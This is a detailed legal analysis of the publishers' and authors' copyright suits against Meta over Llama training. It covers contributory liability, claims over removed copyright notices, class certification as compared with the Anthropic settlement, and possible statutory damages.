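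Judge Chhabria has not yet resolved this. According to MLex's *Meta fails to dismiss Entrepreneur Media's US copyright claims* (2026), he refused on 30 March to dismiss Entrepreneur Media's contributory claim because its allegations suggested that Meta had to upload works to download them, and so enabled others to infringe. Meta had told him about Cox five days earlier. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Chhabria denies Meta’s motion to dismiss Entrepreneur Media’s contributory infringement claim* (2026) points out that he did not cite Cox and discussed Meta's knowledge more than its intent. He will probably have to address intent at summary judgment.

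Two other judges have ruled differently on secondary claims against Meta. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss* (2026) let the adult film studio's contributory claim continue. Judge Lee thought that giving people access to Meta's computers and networks would not be enough under Cox, but the studio also alleged that Meta had set up tools tailored to infringement through BitTorrent. In Michigan, a judge dismissed every secondary claim in a suit over Eminem songs in the music libraries of Meta's social media platforms, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style, LLC v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). The publishers' allegations are closer to the studio's, because both concern Meta's own torrenting.

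### What remains for Zuckerberg if training is fair use

A person can be liable for contributing to infringement only if infringement occurred. If Judge Chhabria again finds that both the training and the downloads were fair use, most of the claim against Zuckerberg will fail, even if the publishers find written proof that he ordered Meta to torrent LibGen.

The claim could still cover downloads that Meta never used for training, if Judge Chhabria treats them as Judge Alsup treated Anthropic's library. It could also cover the training downloads if Chhabria changes his mind about them. In either case, the publishers would need to show that Zuckerberg encouraged those particular downloads.

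The uploads are the infringement most likely to survive a fair use ruling, because they gave books to people who were not training Llama. But the evidence against Zuckerberg is also weakest on the uploads. The publishers would have to show that he knew about the torrenting, understood that it involved uploading and encouraged it anyway. An employee's worry that seeding might be "legally not OK" does not help the publishers unless someone passed it on to him.

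Winning against Zuckerberg would probably not get the publishers much more money. If he and Meta are jointly liable for infringing a book's copyright, the publishers can recover only one award of statutory damages for that book, and Meta can afford to pay it. The claim is more useful for getting his testimony and pressuring Meta to settle.

### What the publishers must prove about CMI

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts the removal of CMI in section 1202(b). A plaintiff suing over removal has to prove that:

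1. the work carried CMI;
2. the defendant intentionally removed or altered it without permission from the copyright owner or the law;
3. the defendant knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that this would induce, enable, facilitate or conceal an infringement.

The third requirement is usually the hardest to prove. In Stevens v. CoreLogic (2018), photographers sued a company whose software removed identifying data from their pictures of houses. They lost because they had no evidence that the company knew, or should have known, that removing the data would probably lead to infringement. The Ninth Circuit held that a possibility of infringement was not enough.

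If the CMI claim succeeds, Meta could owe statutory damages of $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation. Removing the notices from one million works could therefore cost it at least $2.5 billion.

The publishers say Meta wrote scripts to delete copyright management information from the beginning and end of works it torrented from LibGen, and removed it from every book in Books3. Their best evidence of intent is that Meta allegedly left this information in public domain books from Project Gutenberg, although it trained Llama on both collections at the same time. They argue that if Meta had only been cleaning its data, it would have cleaned everything the same way.

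But the publishers also quote a Llama research manager who said Meta sometimes removed copyright text "as part of common cleaning" because it was so repetitive. This is a plausible innocent reason, since repeated boilerplate is poor training material. The Gutenberg comparison makes that explanation less convincing, unless Meta can explain why it treated that collection differently.

The publishers also rely on Meta's secrecy. Employees agreed never to disclose publicly that they had trained on LibGen, and Meta did not name the datasets behind Llama 2 or Llama 3. This suggests that Meta had something to hide, but not that it deleted the copyright notices to hide it. Meta named Books3 as a source for the first Llama model, so deleting the notices could hardly have concealed its use of Books3 there.

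### Why the authors' CMI claim failed

The Kadrey authors made a similar claim. Vanderbilt Law School's *Meta Faces Copyright Claims* explains that Judge Chhabria let it proceed in March 2025 because they had adequately alleged that Meta removed CMI to conceal infringement. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Chhabria allows Kadrey plaintiffs to proceed against Meta with DMCA CMI* (2025) reports that he also held that the removal interfered with a kind of property right, which gave the authors standing to sue.

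Two days after his fair use decision in Kadrey, Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also ruled for Meta on the claim that it had unlawfully removed copyright notices. Section 1202(b) applies only if the removal helps or hides infringement, and the Copyright Act says that fair use is not infringement. Because Chhabria had found Meta's copying to be fair use, he concluded that there was no infringement for the removal to help or hide.

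He thought any other result would be strange, because Congress would have excused people for making fair use of a work but penalised them for deleting "some boilerplate" along the way. Violating Section 1202 can also be a crime, and he found it inconceivable that someone could commit a crime by assisting a lawful use. The Kadrey plaintiffs cited Murphy v. Millennium Radio Group (2015), in which a New Jersey judge let a CMI claim continue despite fair use, but he rejected that judge's reasoning. The publishers can also cite Murphy, but they would need to give him a better argument for following it.

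The authors might have argued that the uploads were a separate infringement, since Judge Chhabria had not decided whether the uploads were fair use. He addressed this in a footnote. The authors' only surviving theory was that Meta removed copyright management information so that Llama would be less likely to repeat it and reveal what Meta had trained it on. Even if that were true, he wrote, they had neither alleged nor shown that leaving the notices in would have revealed any uploading.

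### Whether the publishers' version can succeed

The publishers' main theory is the same. They also argue that Llama produces text without naming its author and that missing copyright notices make it easier for other people to infringe. These added arguments could matter if the court finds that training was fair use but that something else infringed.

| Possible infringement | How removing CMI might have helped or hidden it | Main weakness |
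|---|---|---|
| Training | Llama became less likely to reveal which works Meta had used | Fails if training was fair use |
| Downloading | Owners had less reason to suspect that Meta had their works | A notice names the publisher, not the pirate site a copy came from |
| Uploading | No clear connection | Meta allegedly removed the notices after it got the files |
| Llama's outputs | Users receive copied text with no author's name or copyright notice | A passage from the middle of a book would usually have no notice anyway |

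The uploading theory also has a technical problem. BitTorrent clients reject altered pieces, so Meta must have uploaded the original files with their copyright notices still in place.

The publishers have a better chance of avoiding the 2025 ruling if they rely on Llama's outputs, because a finding that training was fair would not necessarily make every output lawful. They point out that Llama continued James Stewart's calculus textbook without naming Stewart or Cengage. But they would have to prove that the output infringed, that removing the copyright notice from the front of the book contributed to the infringement, and that Meta had reason to expect this. They have alleged very little to connect the removal to the infringement.

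The publishers' CMI claim can probably survive a motion to dismiss. Judge Chhabria rejected the authors' CMI claim in Kadrey only at summary judgment, after he had found fair use. Nine months later, he refused to dismiss Entrepreneur Media's CMI claim in the same ruling that addressed its contributory claim. He is likely to decide fair use before the CMI claim in Elsevier too, so the publishers' CMI claim will mostly depend on whether they win on training.

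Even then, Meta could argue that it reasonably believed the training was fair use. In his 2025 order, Judge Chhabria cited Ninth Circuit precedent that infringement is not wilful if the infringer reasonably believed it was fair use. He did not say whether a reasonable but mistaken belief would defeat a CMI claim. Meta would cite its victory in Kadrey as evidence that its belief was reasonable, and the publishers would cite the employees who called LibGen illegal in 2022.

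## What publishers change as plaintiffs, and who would be in the class

The thirteen Kadrey authors could give evidence about little beyond their own books. The publishers have sales records for novels, textbooks and journals, so they can show what happened across whole markets after Meta released Llama. But authors and publishers often hold rights in the same book, and the publishers want to represent both groups, which makes their case harder to organise.

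### Evidence the authors did not have

A publisher knows how many copies of each title it sold, when, and to what kind of customer, while an author usually learns about sales from royalty statements. The publisher's experts can compare sales of travel guides, which Llama might replace, with sales of books that seem harder to replace, before and after each release of the model. They would still have to estimate how many sales the publisher would have lost to a model trained without copyrighted books.

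The publishers' complaint describes several businesses where losses might show up differently. Students might stop buying study aids and other extras before they stop buying the textbook. Trade publishers, which sell to general readers, depend on people who read many books in one genre. Elsevier sells access to its journals through its ScienceDirect database. If a customer cut its subscription and gave chatbots as the reason, that would be better evidence of lost sales than anything in the complaint.

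The publishers can also afford to hire the economists and computer scientists they need to study sales and test Llama on their books. RELX, which owns Elsevier, has a market value of £43 billion, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Open season’ on scholars’ rights if Elsevier loses Meta fight* (2026).

The publishers have more data than the Kadrey authors, who lost because they had almost none, but their records could also hurt them. Meta can demand sales figures in discovery, the stage when each side must hand over evidence. If textbook revenue has risen since 2023, Meta's experts will point to the increase. Meta can also cite the AI research tools that journal publishers sell, if those are doing well.

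### Who can sue over a book

Under the Copyright Act, the legal or beneficial owner of an exclusive right can sue for its infringement. The legal owner holds the right itself, and the beneficial owner is usually an author who has transferred the right to a publisher in return for royalties. The publisher and the author can therefore both sue over the same book.

The publishers' complaint already contains this overlap. Hachette and Turow both list his novel *Innocent* among their sample works. McGraw Hill lists *Essentials of Investments*, and two of that textbook's authors, Zvi Bodie and Alan Marcus, are suing Meta in a different case.

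Turow's position is slightly awkward because his company owns the copyrights in his published books. In Bartz, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025) held that Andrea Bartz and Kirk Wallace Johnson could not represent the class personally because they had transferred their rights to their own companies, but Judge Alsup accepted the companies as representatives. Turow's company is also a plaintiff, so his company's ownership should not cause a serious problem.

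The wording of book contracts could cause more trouble. Charles Graeber, the third writer in Bartz, had given his publisher the exclusive right to reproduce *The Good Nurse* in print, audio and electronic formats. Johnson's contract for another book gave the publisher an exclusive right "to publish" it. Meta might argue that a right to publish does not cover copying for AI training, especially since it found in 2023 that book publishers usually did not hold the right to license such training.

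This argument is stronger against the training count than against the downloading count, because a pirated e-book is an ordinary digital copy of the kind publishers sell, whoever controls the training rights. The publishers say they owned or controlled each sample work "in whole or in relevant part", but they will have to produce the contracts. They should find ownership easiest to prove for journal articles, because authors usually sign the copyright over to the journal's publisher.

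### The proposed class

The publishers want to represent every copyright owner who meets all of these conditions:

- They are a legal or beneficial owner, "in whole or in part", of a registered copyright.
- The work is a book with an International Standard Book Number (ISBN), or a journal article with a Digital Object Identifier (DOI) or an International Standard Serial Number (ISSN).
- Meta, without the owner's authorisation, downloaded the work by torrent or in a web scrape, distributed it while torrenting, or copied it to develop or train a Llama model.
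- The owner registered the work within three months of publication, or within five years of publication and before Meta copied or distributed it.

The class period starts on 1 October 2022 at the latest and has no end date. The registration condition excludes many works. Its purpose is to leave out those registered too late, because their owners generally cannot claim statutory damages and would have to prove their individual losses.

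The words "in whole or in part" may be too broad. A film company that holds only the screen rights to a novel owns part of its copyright, so it would be in the class even though Meta didn't use those rights. In Bartz, Judge Alsup avoided this problem by limiting the class to owners of the right to reproduce the book. Judge Chhabria could narrow the publishers' definition in a similar way.

Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the tests for certifying a class. The publishers must show that:

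- the class has too many members for them all to join the suit individually (numerosity);
- its members share questions of law or fact (commonality);
- the named plaintiffs' claims resemble those of other members (typicality);
- the named plaintiffs and their lawyers will represent everyone fairly (adequacy).

To seek damages for a class, the publishers must also show that the shared questions outweigh the individual ones (predominance) and that a class action is better than separate suits. They also rely on the part of the class-action rule that covers injunctions, where class members normally have no right to opt out.

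The publishers should easily show numerosity. Predominance will probably be the hardest test, because the court might have to decide ownership, copying and harm separately for millions of works. Law360's *Meta Nears Beating Cert. Bid By Artist Suing Over IP In Ads* reports that another California judge was inclined to refuse to certify a class of artists who say Meta let advertisers use their work. She was concerned about commonality and typicality. The publishers have a better argument on both, because they complain about Meta's own downloads from a few large collections, whereas in the artists' case many different advertisers chose which work to use.

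### How Bartz became a class action

Judge Alsup certified a class in Bartz on 17 July 2025, about three weeks after his fair use ruling. The plaintiffs had first proposed classes that included authors but not publishers. According to a later order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025), Alsup questioned how such classes would work when an author had assigned all the relevant rights to a publisher. He then suggested a class of everyone who owned the right to reproduce a book.

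He certified a class only for books that Anthropic had downloaded from LibGen and from the Pirate Library Mirror, a copy of Z-Library. Four features made it workable:

1. Anthropic had taken whole collections, so the plaintiffs could prove the downloading once for everyone.
2. It had also downloaded catalogues listing titles, authors, publishers and ISBNs.
3. The LibGen catalogue gave a hash for each file, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If Anthropic's copy produced the same code, it was the same file.
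4. Copyright registrations identified the likely owners, and each book could receive only one award.

Anthropic argued that the catalogues contained errors. Judge Alsup replied that evidence from Anthropic's own expert suggested an error rate below 1%, and that both sides could use common methods to find the mistakes. He still made certification conditional on a complete list of works, and told the plaintiffs to leave out any book for which the pirate site had supplied only an empty file.

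He refused to certify a class for Books3. Its files came with less information and were less often complete, so he thought it would be too difficult to identify the titles and authors. He also refused to certify a class for books that Anthropic had bought and scanned.

Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit to review the certification, but the parties settled in August 2025 before it ruled. The court approved the $1.5 billion settlement on 20 July 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) gives these figures:

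| Item | Figure |
|---|---|
| Works on the final list | 482,460 |
| Payment per work, before costs and fees | About $3,000 |
| Works that owners had claimed by April 2026 | 440,490 (91.3%) |
| Valid requests to opt out | 350, covering 1,802 works |

The class's lawyers received about $101.5 million, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*. That is roughly 7% of the fund, far below the settlement's 25% limit.

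The owners gave up only their claims over Anthropic's past copying, and kept any claims over its models' output and its future conduct. If Meta settled on the same terms, the publishers could still sue over a version of a textbook chapter that Llama generated.

### Whether the publishers' class would work

Parts of the publishers' class closely resemble the one in Bartz. Meta also torrented LibGen, so the publishers can use the same kind of catalogue. Textbook authors allege in Sullivan v. Meta that Meta compared the pirated titles in LibGen with books available to license. If it did, Meta could hardly say that it had no practical way to identify those titles.

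| Feature | Bartz | Elsevier |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Books | Books and journal articles |
| Sources | Two pirate libraries with catalogues | Several pirate libraries, web scrapes and training data |
| Owners | Anyone with the right to reproduce the book | Anyone who owns any part of the copyright |
| Conduct | Downloading | Downloading, uploading and training |
| Fair use when the judge considered certification | Judge Alsup had rejected it for the pirated library | Undecided for these plaintiffs, though Meta won in Kadrey |

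Identifying journal articles should be manageable if the catalogues give their DOIs, since an ISSN identifies only the journal. The web scrapes are much harder, because a page copied from a pirate site may contain part of a book with no title or ISBN. Judge Alsup's reason for rejecting the Books3 class would apply even more strongly to this material.

Meta may have uploaded some books and not others, so the publishers would need torrenting records that show, for every book in the class, whether Meta uploaded it.

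Fair use could be the biggest obstacle to a class action. Judge Alsup's objection to Anthropic's pirated library applied equally to every book in it, but Judge Chhabria expects market dilution to affect romances, news articles and famous authors' novels differently. If he is right, Meta might have a good defence for some works and a bad one for others, so a single trial might not settle fair use for the whole class.

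The publishers could ask for subclasses for trade books, textbooks and journals, each with its own market evidence. More cautiously, they could seek a class for the LibGen and Anna's Archive downloads and leave training for later. That would be closest to Bartz, but it would help the publishers only if Judge Chhabria changed his mind about whether downloading for training is fair use.

If the court certified a class before ruling on fair use, a victory for Meta would bind every class member who had not opted out, not just the seven named plaintiffs.

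### What a million works could cost Meta

Statutory damages normally range from $750 to $30,000 for each work, rising to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Suppose the final class covered one million registered works:

- At the minimum, Meta would owe 1,000,000 × $750 = $750 million.
- At the maximum for wilful infringement, it would owe 1,000,000 × $150,000 = $150 billion.

The highest figure is 200 times the lowest, and a jury would choose the amount. At about $3,000 a work, as in Bartz, the total would be $3 billion. A 2% chance of a $150 billion verdict would also cost Meta $3 billion on average, so Meta might prefer to settle even if it expected to win.

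Anthropic faced the same pressure. Its lawyers had based an estimate of possible damages on five million works, which at $750 each would come to $3.75 billion. It agreed to settle less than seven weeks after Judge Alsup certified the class. The timing suggests certification mattered, though Anthropic had also just lost a ruling on its pirated library.

Meta has better reasons to fight. It is a much larger company, and it won on the downloads in Kadrey. A verdict near the maximum also might not survive an appeal. In Wakefield v. ViSalus (2022), a case about unlawful robocalls, the Ninth Circuit told a trial judge to consider whether $925 million in statutory damages was unconstitutionally excessive.

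The figure of one million works is only an assumption. Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, but removing duplicates and applying the ISBN and registration rules left 482,460 works, about 7% of that number. The final list of works in the Meta case could be larger because it would include journal articles.

The parties may also dispute how to count the articles. The Copyright Act treats all the parts of a compilation as one work for statutory damages, so Meta could argue that a journal issue containing 20 articles qualifies for a single award. The minimum for the issue would then be $750 instead of $15,000. In VHT v. Zillow (2023), a case about photographs of houses, the Ninth Circuit asked whether each photograph had independent economic value. Elsevier can argue that its articles do, because it distributes them individually through ScienceDirect.

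### Textbook authors who want their own lawyers

Seven plaintiffs filed Sullivan v. Meta in San Francisco on 2 July 2026 as a class action for textbook authors. They include Michael Sullivan, who writes mathematics textbooks, and Kenneth Saladin, who tried to join the publishers' case in New York. Their publishers include Elsevier, Cengage, McGraw Hill and units of Macmillan, so these authors are suing Meta separately from their publishers.

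The authors argue that textbooks have an unusual market because instructors choose the books, students pay for them, and publishers regularly issue new editions. They say that proving Llama takes sales from textbooks requires evidence about how colleges choose them and how new editions make money. They have asked Judge Chhabria to appoint their lawyers as interim counsel for a subclass of textbook authors, which would let those lawyers speak for the group before he decides whether to certify a class.

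The publishers opposed the textbook authors' bid on 6 October. PayAuthors' *Publishers suing Meta oppose textbook authors' bid* (2026) reports their argument that authors and publishers "rise or fall together" in proving infringement. They said that their class already includes textbook authors and that certification in Sullivan is at least fifteen months away. They also argued that any conflict over dividing the money is speculative until there is money to divide.

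The Kadrey authors, whose summary judgment briefs are now due on 16 December, also opposed the request. PayAuthors' *Kadrey authors also oppose textbook authors' bid* (2026) reports that they called Sullivan "a repackaged version of the Kadrey cases". They cited Bartz, where authors and publishers were in one class and shared the payment for each book.

Bartz supports the publishers on whether one class can include both authors and publishers. It helps them less on how to divide the money. Its settlement let authors and publishers of other books choose a default split, but those of educational works had to follow their contracts. An author would get $1,500 of a $3,000 award if it were divided equally, but only $450 under a textbook contract that gives the author 15%. Textbook authors therefore have good reason to want someone bargaining for them before a settlement sets the rules.

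The case for separate lawyers is weaker now, because authors and publishers both need to prove that Llama takes sales from textbooks, and the publishers have most of the evidence. A textbook subclass could include both groups while they try to prove infringement, and the judge could appoint separate lawyers later if the two groups disagreed about a settlement.

The textbook authors may have had doubts themselves. PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria refuses to push back briefing on textbook authors' bid* (2026) reports that the parties asked for more time, saying a delay would avoid unnecessary work if the authors withdrew their request. Judge Chhabria refused on 9 October because they had asked on the day the opposing briefs were due, and kept the hearing on 29 October. There seems to be no report of a ruling since.

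### Academic authors and the publisher Elsevier

The class would include scholars who kept some of the copyright in a registered journal article. But many scholars sign the relevant rights over to the publisher and receive no royalties. Authors Alliance points out that the publisher is then the class member. The scholar cannot opt out and has no direct say in a settlement.

The group also doubts that Elsevier can fairly represent the scholars in the class, since many academics have boycotted the company over its business practices. This objection has some force, but disliking a company's prices is different from having opposing interests in the lawsuit. Scholars who want AI developers to use their work have a clearer conflict with Elsevier. In Bartz, Judge Alsup answered a similar objection by saying that such people could opt out and license their work for free. That answer would not help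 those who had assigned their rights, or those who objected to a class-wide injunction.

Open licences make it harder to say who belongs to the class. Many journals publish articles under Creative Commons licences, which let anyone copy an article on certain conditions, such as naming the author. The publishers' class definition covers only works that Meta used without authorisation. Judge Chhabria might therefore have to decide whether an article's licence permits AI training, and whether Meta met the licence's conditions, before he could tell whether the article belongs in the class. He could avoid this by excluding openly licensed articles.

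One of Elsevier's sample works, a paper on liver tumours, had funding from the US National Institutes of Health and is free to read on PubMed Central, a public archive. Free access doesn't give Meta permission to copy the paper, but Elsevier will find it harder to argue that it lost a sale to Llama when readers could already get the paper for free.

Authors Alliance also fears that a publishers' victory could weaken fair use for researchers who analyse large numbers of texts by computer. Judge Chhabria has suggested that a nonprofit training a model for medical research might still have a good defence, so this harm is not inevitable. A settlement that let Meta train on Elsevier's articles for a fee might also do little for scholars.

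Other experts think scholars would gain if the publishers won. Alina Trapova, who teaches intellectual property law at University College London, told Times Higher Education that Elsevier seems to be "fighting for the rights of authors", even though it is mainly protecting its business. She stressed that academics need credit for their work, which anonymous or invented AI summaries do not provide. Emily Hudson, a law professor at Oxford, expected most academics to side with Elsevier but warned that the publisher might accept licensing deals they would dislike.

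Caroline Ball of the Open Book Collective, which promotes open access publishing, doubted that scholars would receive much of any payout. She also thought a win for Meta would mean "open season" on copyrighted material. Both could be true. A publishers' victory would give copyright holders more control over how AI companies use research, but for many articles Elsevier would decide whether to license them and would keep the fee.

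### Suing without a class

Some copyright owners are not waiting for a class. The textbook publisher Cognella sued Meta on its own the day before the larger publishers filed. The 231 authors who filed four suits in October 2026 use the same law firms. PayAuthors reports that they rejected a class action because they want a jury to set damages for each work. They object to class settlements that resolve claims "for pennies on the dollar".

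One of the four suits, led by the novelist Jacqueline Winspear, lists 232 works. At the Bartz rate of $3,000 per work, they would bring in $696,000. At the maximum for wilful infringement, $150,000 per work, they would bring in $34.8 million. An author with a well-documented claim might reasonably risk losing on fair use and getting nothing for the chance of a larger award.

These authors may fall within the publishers' class definition, so if Judge Chhabria certifies the class, they will need to opt out to keep their own suits. If they do, Meta would still face those suits after any class settlement. Very few owners opted out in Bartz, so opt-outs might not prevent a deal, but Meta would probably pay less for a settlement that left hundreds of authors free to go to trial.
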